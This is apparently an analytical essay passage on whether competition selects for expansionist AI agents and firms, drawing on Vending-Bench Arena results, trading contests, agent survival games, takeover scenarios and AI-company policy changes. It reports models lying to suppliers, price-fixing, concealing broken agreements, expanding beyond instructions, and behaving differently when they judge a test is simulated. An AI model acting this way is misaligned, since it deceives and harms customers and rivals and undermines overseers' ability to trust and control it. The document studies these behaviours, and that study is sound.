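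In the multi-agent version, Vending-Bench Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email and trade with each other. The next table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) with press accounts of the April and July results. The April account, Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026), relays a post by Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI made the winning model.

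| Results from 2026 | Who earned more | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| April | GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds; GPT-5.5 used clean tactics |
| May | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 beat Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 fixed prices, but less often than earlier Claude models |
| June | GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat Fable 5 | Only Fable 5 started price-fixing; Opus 4.8 joined in; GPT-5.5 never did |
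| July | GPT-5.6 Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 | Broken agreements: GPT-5.6 Sol 2, Opus 5 11, Kimi K3 1 |

Early in one run, Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing unethical and illegal, but it later considered proposing it under the name "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so it could control the competitor's prices.

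According to TechFeed, Opus 5 broke a pricing agreement with Kimi K3 and did not disclose this for a week, while both competitors undercut Kimi K3. Opus 5 also started a wholesale business without being asked and offered other operators bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 paid customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs.

If developers are selecting these models for honesty, as the comparison with domestication suggests, progress has been uneven. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 lacked most of its predecessors' deceptive behavior, but that some of it reappeared in Fable 5.

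### Why the aggressive models did not win

The models that colluded or broke agreements most often did not finish first in June or July, which counts against the idea that ruthless agents automatically outgrow the rest. One possible reason is that a cartel also helps competitors who stay out of it. Suppose a can of Coke costs every machine $1, two colluding machines sell it for $2, and a third sells it for $1.80. Andon Labs notes that Arena customers almost always pick the cheapest option. The third machine would then make nearly every sale, earning 80 cents a can, while the colluding machines would earn $1 a can but sell almost nothing.

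The results don't show that honesty raises earnings either, because the models also differ in skill. Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 and earned less, but Andon Labs attributes the lower earnings largely to poor management. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers, accepted prices about twice as high, and often left its machine mostly empty. When Andon Labs had it reason less, its earnings in the single-agent test improved a lot, though not to the level of Opus 4.7. A cleaner comparison would change one model's willingness to collude without changing its other abilities.

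The experiments also had few runs. The June comparison used five Arena runs. Andon Labs also tested the models in other business simulations, where Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally likely to collude, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But Andon Labs found that the fraction of emails about coordination was also more than twice as large for Fable 5.

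### Trading with real money

In October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran a contest called Alpha Arena, in which six language models each received $10,000 to trade cryptocurrency futures in a real market for about two and a half weeks. Qwen3 Max finished first with a gain of about 22%, and DeepSeek's model gained about 5%. The other four lost money, and GPT-5 lost the most, about 63%.

The models could use *leverage*, which means taking a position larger than the money behind it. At ten times leverage, a 1% rise in the price earns 10% on the trader's own money, and a 10% fall loses all of it. The Kelly rule favors leverage only for a trader with a large enough advantage over the market, and the contest was too short to establish that any of these models had one.

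Luck alone could produce a spread this wide. If a coin's price typically moves by 3% a day, the balance of a model holding it at five times leverage typically moves by about 15% a day, and by about 60% in either direction over 17 days. The contest shows that models given real money will take risks large enough to lose most of it. Ranking their trading ability would require many more contests or much longer ones.

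Short contests also favor recklessness, unlike long ones. Suppose ten agents make separate even-money bets, each with a 60% chance of winning. One follows the Kelly rule and stakes 20% of its wealth each round, while the other nine stake everything. After three rounds, the chance that at least one of the nine has won every bet is 89%. An agent that has done so holds eight times its starting money, while the Kelly agent has at most 1.73 times. After twenty rounds, the chance that any of the nine has money left is about 1 in 3,000. An observer who stopped after three rounds would probably conclude that betting everything is the best strategy.

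The Arena's rules can add to this effect. *Andon Labs*, a page summarizing tests described in an Anthropic report, quotes a prompt telling the models that after a year "only the most profitable agents will be allowed to continue operating". Under that rule, a model that expects to finish last has nothing to lose by gambling, because ending the year with $3,000 is no better than ending it with nothing. A firm that can survive on modest profits lacks this reason to gamble.

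### Survival among copies of one model

*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) describes a game in which sixteen agents, all controlled by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compete to stay alive on a grid. The agents gather food, trade and attack each other. Each agent uses up a fixed amount of food each turn and dies if it has none left. The prompt contains no advice on strategy. Pasichnyk ran 22 games, varying the amount of food used per turn across six of them while keeping the food supply constant.

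| Food cost per turn | Trades | Attacks | Survivors | Turns played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 11 | 76 | 3 | 60 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 4 | 60 |
| 4 | 12 | 63 | 2 | 60 |
| 5 | 29 | 61 | 2 | 60 |
| 6 | 16 | 39 | 1 | 58 |
| 7 | 8 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under moderate pressure, but the agents in the harshest game in the table traded little in total mainly because they soon died. That game lasted only a third as long as most of the others. It had 0.4 trades per turn, about twice as many as the easiest games and not far below the peak of 0.48. In earlier games with food costs of 8 to 15, the agents died within 5 to 12 turns and spent most of that time moving in search of food. Most settings had only one run, so the peak itself could be due to chance.

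In a different version, food was easy to get and the agents could reproduce if they persuaded a partner. The agents made no attacks in 40 turns, compared with 76 in 60 turns in one of the survival games where food was equally easy to get. This was also a single run, on a smaller grid and with other changes to the rules, so the chance to reproduce may not explain the lack of attacks.

Many agents died in these games, but no strategy could spread by selection, because the same model made every decision and each game started afresh. In the version with reproduction, offspring inherited traits such as strength and speed, but only three were born. The experiment shows how one model responds to scarcity. It would test selection if survivors passed on different prompts or memories over many generations.

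### Simulated customers and real ones

El and Zou tested whether their simulated shoppers predicted real people's choices. In 925 comparisons, people preferred the trained Llama model's product description to the untrained one's 520 times, or 56.2%, which is close to the rate in the simulation. But people only said which description would make them more likely to buy. The test didn't measure whether they would buy from the same seller again after discovering, for example, that a watch case wasn't silicone as described.

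Arena customers who choose almost entirely by price do little to punish a seller that ignores complaints. Real customers might demand a refund, warn their friends or go to another machine. They can also take advantage of the agent. When a version of Claude ran a small shop at Anthropic, employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money over time. Simulations could therefore overstate both how profitable harsh tactics are and how well an agent would keep its profits.

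Agents may behave differently when they know the customers aren't real. In one run, Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were part of the simulation. Five days before the July results appeared, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. Different test conditions might explain why that report appears to conflict with the July results.

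AI Engineer (2026) summarizes a talk in which Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson discussed the problem that an evaluator can't tell whether a test shows how an agent would treat a real customer or how it behaves when it thinks nobody can get hurt. Partly for this reason, Andon Labs has since given agents a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to run. According to TechFeed, Petersson does not accept that a model is safe just because it misbehaves only in simulations, since nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from a real business.

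### Aggressive tactics and open-ended goals

Vending-Bench gives every model the same open-ended goal, to make as much money as possible, so the Arena results are not evidence about whether competition favors such goals. The models lied, colluded and tried to control their competitors while pursuing that goal, but GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel. The differences in conduct between GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 must therefore come from something else, such as their training.

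A satiable agent could also have reasons to use aggressive tactics in the Arena. Suppose its only aim is to keep its machine running, so it needs money only for that. If the least profitable agents face shutdown, it has to earn more than its competitors, and it may lie to a supplier or break an agreement to do so. Conversely, an agent with an open-ended goal could be scrupulously honest because it expects to keep its customers for decades.

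Opus 5's move into wholesale is the closest thing in these experiments to expansionist behavior, because the model found a way to grow that its instructions had not mentioned. An agent told to reach a certain balance and stop might have done the same if wholesale were the quickest way to get there, but nobody ran that comparison.

A fairly simple experiment could have the same model operate every machine, with half the copies told to make as much money as possible and half told to build up $5,000 and then hold it. Agents that earned more could open more machines the following year. The experiment would mainly test whether the uncapped agents grew faster while both groups were still below $5,000. It would need to cover several simulated years, because Kimi K3 earned only about $3,200 in the July Arena and would not have reached the cap in one year.

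## When the open-ended goal belongs to the owner

In the experiment just described, half the agents would stop at $5,000. Their owner could still get unlimited growth by collecting the money whenever an agent reached its cap and using it to start another agent. Because Premise 1 covers firms as well as agents, the argument requires only a principal (the person or organization on whose behalf an agent acts) who always wants more, not an AI agent with an open-ended goal.

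### A growing company of satiable agents

Suppose the owner of a delivery company gives 1,000 AI agents one task each every month. One agent leases a warehouse, another recruits thirty drivers, and a third negotiates a price for tires. Each task costs $10,000 and brings in an average of $10,200 by the end of the month, when the agent shuts down. If the owner spends the gains, she can keep paying for 1,000 tasks a month indefinitely. If she reinvests them, the number of tasks grows by 2% a month, or about 27% a year, and reaches about 10,800 a month after ten years. The company would grow this way even though testing every agent would find none with a goal beyond its own task.

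Limiting each agent doesn't limit their combined effect. An agent that fills one depot's diesel tank and stops is harmless, but 400 doing so in the same week could use up the region's supply and leave a hospital without fuel, even if none of them has information about the others.

Several instrumental pressures therefore reappear in the company as a whole:

| Possible aim | Agent with one task | Owner who wants unlimited growth |
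|---|---|---|
| Money and computing power | Only what the task needs | As much as possible |
| Staying in operation | Until the task is done | Keeps the company going, but can replace any agent |
| Keeping goals unchanged | Until the task is done | Wants to change agents' goals easily |
| Political influence | Only if the task requires it | Useful for most kinds of expansion |

Resistance to shutdown changes the most. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, the delivery company has little reason to keep any one agent running, because it loses at most $10,000 when an agent stops and the owner can give the same task to another copy. She would rather have agents that stop when told, because she reassigns them every month. But she would probably fight a court order to shut them all down, and she could have some of them help, for example by drafting the appeal. A badly designed agent might also resist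 interruption until it finished its task, so limited tasks reduce the risk of resistance but don't eliminate it.

The arrangement becomes harder to supervise as it grows. If the owner spends a minute approving each task, 1,000 tasks a month take about 17 hours, and 10,800 take 180 hours, more than a full-time job. She could hand the approvals to an AI planner and tell it to keep the company growing, but then the company would have an agent with an open-ended goal. Or she could ask a planner each month for the best uses of that month's cash. The company might grow just as fast this way, but it would stop growing if she stopped asking.

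### Why firms might always want more

A corporation can outlive everyone who founded it. Its directors answer to shareholders, most of whom want a high return. Firms also compete for capital, and a company that promises to stop growing at a certain size will struggle to finance a project that pays off only if it grows larger.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described where such competition could lead. In his story, companies buy AI software that recommends business decisions, then let it manage their staff. Companies that automate less fall behind. The most automated ones trade more and more with each other and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

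Each company in the web aims, roughly, to maximize production in its industry. People get cheap goods at first, but board members become unsure whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, no one can stop the companies, because they are too well defended and too many basic needs depend on them. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

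Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, the software replaces managers first, and in another it replaces engineers first. In the third, banks and regulators adapt for a while, but countries with loose rules grow faster, and the strict ones either relax their rules or lose importance. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going even if one member wanders off, so fixing one company or one AI system might not be enough. He recommends building agents that strongly prefer not to marginalize humans and reducing the competitive pressure to produce.

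Readers of the post asked why any company would maximize production if its AI managers really served its shareholders. Competition might force every company to produce efficiently and reinvest, but the shareholders would still own the proceeds and could spend them on clean water.

The story is more plausible if owners give up supervision gradually. Suppose one company's board reviews its AI chief executive's plans every week. A competitor's board reviews plans only once a quarter, so that company wins the contracts that need a quick decision. The first board may then cut its own reviews, though both boards would prefer weekly reviews for everyone. More and more decisions go unchecked, even though neither AI has disobeyed anyone.

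### Whether owners would keep control

Shareholders could correct this later if they could still take their money out or change the company's direction. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people might lose that ability even if AI systems never coordinate to seize power. In their view, economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. About 60% of US GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, most people would lose their main income, and strikes and boycotts would be much less effective. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

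They expect competition to select against decision-makers who resist replacing people. Companies that grow by automating can also spend some of their wealth persuading governments to allow more automation. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising wages would not prove that workers were safe.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between two outcomes that correspond to losing share and losing level. In "relative disempowerment", people may become richer while losing influence over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The hospital that could no longer afford enough diesel is an example of absolute disempowerment.

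Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but not feedback that would limit it. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organize against it, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. This is a good objection to any forecast in which society moves toward disaster without resisting. It doesn't show that the resistance would succeed, and Jedlička expects that conflict could lead to several different outcomes.

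### Why owners might stop

Owners may spend the profits, as in Dutta and Radner's model, or die and leave them to careless heirs.

Owners who hold shares in many companies have another reason for restraint. Suppose an aggressive campaign would raise one delivery company's value by $30 million and lower its main competitor's by $40 million. A founder who owns shares only in the first company would gain, while an index fund that owns 5% of each would lose $500,000. But the fund would gain if the two companies stopped competing and raised their prices, so diversified ownership may protect competitors at the expense of customers.

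A company's own limit also matters less if its shareholders don't have one. Suppose a company reaches its maximum size and pays out all its profits. If the shareholders invest those profits in other companies, the money keeps growing there. We need to know the owners' reinvestment rate as well as each company's to tell whether wealth is compounding.

### Firms with limited aims

Many owners don't want unlimited growth. Hurst and Pugsley (2011) found in *What Do Small Businesses Do?* that most small business owners in the United States have little desire for their businesses to grow big. But premise 1 requires only that a few owners want unlimited growth.

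Some larger firms have owners that cannot spend the profits on themselves. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish companies owned by foundations borrowed less than others, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. They may have survived longer partly because founders tend to give foundations companies that are already successful. Foundation-owned companies can also grow large. Novo Nordisk, a drug maker controlled by a foundation, was for a time the most valuable company in Europe.

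Worker cooperatives can also survive competition. *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?* (Burdín, 2014) found that worker-managed firms in Uruguay had a 24–38% lower risk of closing than conventional firms, after adjusting for other differences. Yet such firms remain a small part of market economies. A type of firm can be good at surviving without becoming common, just as the satiable agent kept its 60 units a year while its share of the economy shrank.

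A public benefit corporation is a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. The charter affects what directors must consider, but it need not limit the company's size. OpenAI's for-profit business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and both have loosened limits they once placed on themselves.

### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise more money. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above the caps was to go to the nonprofit. The caps limited investors' gains but not OpenAI's growth, because the nonprofit would still benefit if the company kept growing after investors reached their caps.

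In October 2025, OpenAI replaced this arrangement with ordinary shares. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft received a 27% stake worth about $135 billion, and that the deal lifted long-standing restrictions on raising capital. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business and held shares worth about $130 billion, or roughly 26% of the company.

In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the change simplified the company's structure and gave the nonprofit Foundation a direct path to major resources. He wrote that the more the company succeeded, the more the Foundation would have to spend on its charitable work, which includes curing diseases. More money can always help with a goal like that, so even a charity can have an open-ended reason to want a company to grow. The Foundation had such a reason under the old caps too,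 but now investors can also gain without limit from the company's growth.

Competition was part of the reason OpenAI decided to drop its capped-profit structure. In a May 2025 letter to employees, chief executive Sam Altman said the structure had made sense when it looked as if one AI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong AI companies. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, had also said it could halve a planned $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

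The immediate cause of the cap's removal was a decision people made after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the Price equation, a decision like this belongs in the second term, which covers changes of policy within a firm. If selection had removed the cap, companies with caps would have lost ground to companies without them, but OpenAI was worth about $500 billion by the time it dropped its cap. Investors may have been willing to pay so much partly because they expected the change. SoftBank's condition could also have produced selection, because keeping the cap might have left OpenAI with $20 billion less to spend on growth.

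### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic limited its growth by a condition rather than a target size. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. A new version dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor, a board member described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

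Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company would find it very hard to meet the strictest requirements. For example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organization RAND called the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

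Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the ability to do safety research. According to the policy, this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, similarly told TIME, in an interview quoted by Futurism, that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers competitive pressure an oversimplified explanation, though not a wrong one.

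By Anthropic's own account, it changed its policy because it expected competitors to overtake it if it paused, though this had not yet happened. Expectations can change behavior much faster than compounding growth can. A small group with a large growth advantage still needs decades to catch up with the rest, whereas a board can abandon a limit in one meeting. But the board may be wrong about what its competitors would do, or may use competition to justify something it wanted to do anyway.

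Anthropic still allows for pausing in some circumstances. In its February policy, it says it will delay development as needed if it has a significant lead and lacks a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all its competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short of theirs. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also said the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances.

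In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in releasing its latest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the delay was meant to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that chief executive Dario Amodei might extend it in January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A single rise is weak evidence about what investors will tolerate, but it counts against the idea that they always punish restraint.

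The compounding formula suggests that a short pause need not be ruinous. If a company grows by 30% a year and a pause stops its growth for six weeks, it ends up about 3% smaller than a competitor that kept going. If both then grow at 30%, the gap stays at 3%. If the company paused for six weeks every year, it would take about 23 years to fall to half the competitor's size. The gap would be much larger if customers left permanently during a pause, or if the competitor used those weeks to gain a lasting technical lead.

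### Controlling owners instead of agents

If the open-ended goal belongs to a person, other people have familiar ways to influence her. A government can tax her, a competitor can sue her, and her family may persuade her that she has enough. OpenAI's board made several changes to its plans because of its talks with the two attorneys general. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

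Satiable agents can also make an owner easier to stop. Suppose a court finds that the delivery company broke the law and freezes the owner's authority to issue new tasks. The 10,800 agents finish their work by the end of the month and shut down, without anyone having to find them. If the same agents had open-ended goals and their own bank accounts, they might keep growing after the owner lost control of them.

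On the other hand, an ambitious owner can use satiable agents to do things none of them would do on its own. Some agents may refuse plainly harmful tasks, but most steps in taking over a market look harmless separately. A developer that tests its agents one at a time could certify every agent in the delivery company as modest and miss that together they are buying a region's diesel. To catch that, an inspector would need to know which agents work for the same owner and add up what they buy. A spending limit would have to apply to the owner's whole fleet, because an owner limited to $10,000 a month per agent can still spend $108 million a month by running 10,800 agents.

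## Penalties from rivals and the public

A spending limit restrains an owner's fleet before the fleet does harm. Competitors, customers and the public can also respond after the harm is done, by suing the owner, refusing to trade or pressing a developer to withdraw a model. *Policing* means penalties that other agents, firms or people impose on a member of the population that grows at their expense. If the penalties are heavy and likely enough, premise 4 fails, because fast growth is no longer an advantage.

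### How heavy the penalties have to be

Suppose an expansionist grows 30% a year and its rivals grow 10%. Each year there is a probability q that it suffers a penalty costing it a fraction L of everything it owns. Over many years, the logarithm of its wealth grows by an average of ln(1.3) + q × ln(1 − L) a year. It loses its advantage when this falls to ln(1.1), which happens when:

q = ln(1.3/1.1) / −ln(1 − L)

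If a penalty takes half its resources, q is 0.167/0.693, or about 24%. The table also gives q for an expansionist that grows only 12% a year.

| Fraction lost in each penalty | Yearly probability needed at 30% growth | Yearly probability needed at 12% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | 8% |
| 50% | 24% | 2.6% |
| 90% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| 99% | 3.6% | 0.4% |

A slow expansionist loses its growth advantage if penalties take half of its resources about once every 38 years. A fast one would have to lose half about every four years, which is a 24% chance each year, and few penalties short of a court order are that heavy. A regular fine with the same effect would have to take more than 15% of the company's total resources every year. If rivals spend 2% of their own resources each year on policing, the required chance rises from 24% to 27%.

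To weaken expansionists as a group, a penalty also has to move resources to somebody less expansionist. If customers leave one fast-growing company for another, the group loses nothing.

### Penalties that hit a whole lineage

The calculation assumes that each penalty hits the whole expansionist at once. If the expansionist is instead a lineage of a thousand copies with separate bank accounts, and rivals catch the copies one at a time, the losses average out, as they did for independent bets. This requires the surviving copies to keep dividing their money among new ones. The lineage then grows by a factor of 1.3 × (1 − q × L) a year, where q is the yearly probability that a copy is penalized and L is the share of its resources it loses. Penalties that take half of a copy's resources reduce this factor to 1.1 at a yearly probability of 31%, instead of 24%, and penalties that take nine-tenths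 do so at 17%, instead of 7%.

The difference is greatest for complete shutdowns. If rivals shut down 5% of the copies each year, the lineage still grows by about 23% a year. But if there is a 5% chance each year of a shutdown that hits every copy at once, the lineage has only an even chance of lasting 13 or 14 years, and it is certain to end eventually. An owner who cares about proportions, like a Kelly bettor, could tolerate losing a few copies but would try hard to avoid losing all of them. An owner who cares only about average wealth would be indifferent between the two risks, so the threat of a complete shutdown would not deter her, even though it would eventually end her lineage.

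Shutting down a whole lineage is harder to justify than stopping one copy. The same model might run the pumps in a hundred hospitals and a trading firm that is buying up a region's diesel. Opposition to a shutdown will grow with the amount of harmless work the other copies do.

### Farms that refuse to trade

If an expansionist needs to do business with its rivals, they can penalize it without going to court. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) tested whether refusing to trade could keep AI agents generous to humans after humans had lost control of them.

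In his simulation, language models run 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. Each round, every farm picks one of two seeds to plant and then meets a farm that grows the other crop. If both agree to trade, they make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Forty farms are replaced every round, and the more a farm has invested, the more likely it is to win the new ones.

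Each farm's only memory is a "constitution" of up to ten principles, which new farms inherit. After every round, the model revises each constitution based on what just happened. The model also has a 25% chance of rewriting one randomly chosen principle from scratch.

Chassang compared four starting constitutions. Each instructs the farm to give away half or more of its beer, at least when its partner also gives. *Altruists* trade with anyone. *Altruistic enforcers* refuse partners that don't promise at least 40% to humans. *Norm enforcers* also refuse partners that aren't selective about whom they trade with. *Pragmatic norm enforcers* relax these rules when generosity becomes less common. The table gives averages from ten runs of 100 rounds for each constitution.

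| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given to humans | Meetings that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Altruistic enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 77% |

Norm enforcers gave away a larger share than altruistic enforcers, but humans received hardly any more beer because the many refused trades reduced the farms' output. The share had fallen to about 6% by the last twenty rounds under each of the first three constitutions. The pragmatic farms gave more throughout, but their share also declined. Chassang found the same ranking with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

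Selection caused only part of the decline. Each principle had a 2.5% chance of being randomly rewritten each round, so it had only an 8% chance of avoiding a rewrite for 100 rounds, even if keeping it did not hurt the farm. Notes about which seeds grew best also displaced promises to humans. Both effects belong in the second term of the Price equation, which covers unfaithful copying. Chassang set the rates of change high to make the simulations cheaper. Running the simulations again with new farms assigned at random would show how much of the decline was due to selection.

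None of the farms is satiable, since even the altruists invest whatever they don't give away. The experiment tests whether refusing to trade can make up for the growth lost to generosity. A modest agent that gives up growth for some other reason would face a similar disadvantage.

### Why strict enforcement resists one invader but not many

Suppose every farm gives to humans and refuses to trade with selfish farms, but none checks whether its partners also refuse selfish farms. A farm that drops its refusal rule loses no customers, and it can trade with the occasional selfish farm that others turn away. These lax farms can therefore become common, which gives selfish farms plenty of partners. Adding a rule against lax partners, and another against partners that tolerate lax partners, only moves the problem up a level. Chassang proves that this holds as long as the chain of rules ends somewhere.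 The norm enforcers' rule is recursive. It requires partners to have the same rule, so a farm that weakens any part of it loses its trade.

Refusing to trade with selfish farms works against them when they are rare. Suppose enforcer farms give half of their beer to humans and trade only with each other, which leaves selfish farms to trade among themselves. If 1% of farms are selfish, an enforcer finds a partner 99% of the time and keeps half of its beer, so it invests about 0.5 units a round. A selfish farm keeps all its beer but finds a partner only 1% of the time, so it invests 0.01 units.

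But if 40% of farms are selfish, an enforcer invests 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3 units, and a selfish farm invests 0.4. The tipping point is one-third selfish, so a run of mutations that turns a third of the enforcers selfish is enough to start a takeover, whereas enforcers would need to reach two-thirds of the population to take it back.

In a population of ten farms, Chassang's formulas give a single selfish mutant about one chance in 38 of taking over from enforcers, and a single enforcer about one chance in 19,700 of taking over from selfish farms. If mutations are rare and equally common in both directions, the population will be selfish about 512 times as often as it is generous. He thinks generosity would be even rarer than this, because there are far more ways to weaken a promise than to rediscover it.

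The formulas explain the direction of the change better than its speed. With 50 farms, a single selfish mutant would succeed only about once in 400 million attempts, so rare mutations can't explain why generosity collapsed within 100 rounds. In the simulation, many constitutions changed at once, which could have quickly pushed the population past the tipping point.

### Enforcement that adapts to its own numbers

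Strict enforcers do worst when they are outnumbered, because they keep giving beer away while refusing most partners. In Chassang's theoretical model, pragmatic enforcers avoid this by trading with everyone and giving nothing while they are a minority. They refuse outsiders once they make up at least half of the farms, and begin giving beer away only at a larger share. If they are to give away half their beer, they must wait until they make up at least two-thirds of the farms. At that point, a pragmatic farm that keeps half its beer invests as much as a selfish one. Pragmatic farms are therefore never at a disadvantage, and if mutations are rare, the population spends at least half its time with every farm pragmatic and generous.

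The farms in the simulation followed a milder version. They gave at least half when their partner had promised to give and 30% otherwise. They applied their full trading rules only if farms had given away more than 40% on average in the previous round.

In the theoretical version of this adaptation, humans get nothing until the pragmatic farms have won. Before then, a pragmatic farm behaves exactly like a selfish one, so people would have to trust it to become generous later. The farm also needs an accurate figure for what other farms are doing, and a false one could stop its enforcement.

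Refusing to trade works only against agents that need trading partners. A company that owned both barley and hops farms could still brew beer if others refused to trade with it. Chassang accepts that his approach cannot work if production becomes heavily concentrated. The penalty therefore works best while an expansionist is still small and specialized.

### Growth too small to punish

Farms in Chassang's game can also read each other's constitutions before they trade. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, show that a lot can depend on such transparency. In their model, people are still in charge, and companies buy machines to run production. Each machine's software divides the machine's output between new machines, which inherit the software, and goods for people.

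If buyers can read the software perfectly, a machine that makes too many copies of itself sells at a low price, so companies use less of it and it disappears. But if buyers must rely on a slightly unreliable measure of performance, the only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing.

As cheating gets smaller, the penalties shrink faster than the benefits. Suppose that diverting an extra fraction x of output to new machines speeds up a lineage's growth by x, while the expected penalty is 10x². A machine that diverts 20% gains 20 points of growth and loses 40, so its lineage dies out. A machine that diverts 5% gains 5 points and loses only 2.5. If better monitoring made the penalty ten times larger, diverting less than 1% would still bring a net gain. If buyers then judged new machines against ones in use that already divert a little, the next small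 increase would also bring a net gain.

Tyler Cowen commented on an earlier draft in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He suggested that rising costs would make it harder for the machines to keep reproducing, and that people could use better contracts instead of only destroying greedy machines when they found them. In the 2024 version, the penalty comes through market prices.

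Rising costs would limit the number of machines but might not protect people. Suppose machines wear out each year and share a fixed supply of electricity, so that H machines produce 2√H units of output. One machine makes two units, one of which replaces it while the other goes to people. Four machines make four units, all of which are needed to replace them, so the machines stop multiplying but people get nothing.

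Still, people could notice that the shops are emptier without knowing which machines are responsible. They could then restrict all machine-building, just as they could shut down a whole lineage without finding its worst copy. Competition may also take a long time to reach a stable outcome. A lineage with a 1% advantage per generation takes about 70 generations to double relative to the others. That would give people time to respond if a generation took a year, but much less if it took a day.

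### Bands, beehives and bodies

Small human groups have often policed ambitious members. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm describes how the whole community watches for anyone who exploits others. Ridicule or disobedience may be enough to stop them, but even the smallest bands sometimes kill a member who goes too far. After comparing 48 societies, Boehm suggested that all human societies were probably egalitarian before people began to farm.

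Thirty people who camp together in a band can easily see who is bullying whom. Several of them can overpower the strongest man, and he cannot double his strength every few years, as a company growing by 30% a year can. Much of the company's growth may also be hidden from its rivals.

The band's members also benefit directly from stopping a bully. Chassang points out that his problem is harder than the human one because cooperation makes a human group stronger, whereas giving beer to humans does nothing for the farms. Restraining an expansionist is closer to Boehm's case, because its competitors want to keep their own customers and access to computing.

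Honeybee workers police each other for a similar reason. They can lay eggs that develop into males, but other workers eat most of these eggs. A worker is about twice as closely related to the queen's sons as to a half-sister's sons, so removing a half-sister's eggs helps spread her own genes. The biologists Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared ten species of bees and wasps in 2006 and found that fewer workers laid eggs where policing was more effective, even though the insects don't understand the penalty.

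Cancer is an example of policing that often fails. A cell that divides too often takes space and nutrients from its neighbors. Damaged cells usually destroy themselves, and the immune system kills some of those that don't, but about one person in five still develops cancer. The surviving cells tend to be ones the immune system doesn't recognize, so the policing selects for tumors that are hard to detect.

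However, stronger policing can make up for a larger population. Elephants have many times more cells than people but do not get cancer more often, perhaps partly because they have about twenty copies of a gene that stops damaged cells from dividing, while people have one. But nearly all the cells in a body share the same genes and depend on the same animal's survival. Competing companies have much less in common, so they have less reason to accept the same controls.

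### Coalitions against a rising power

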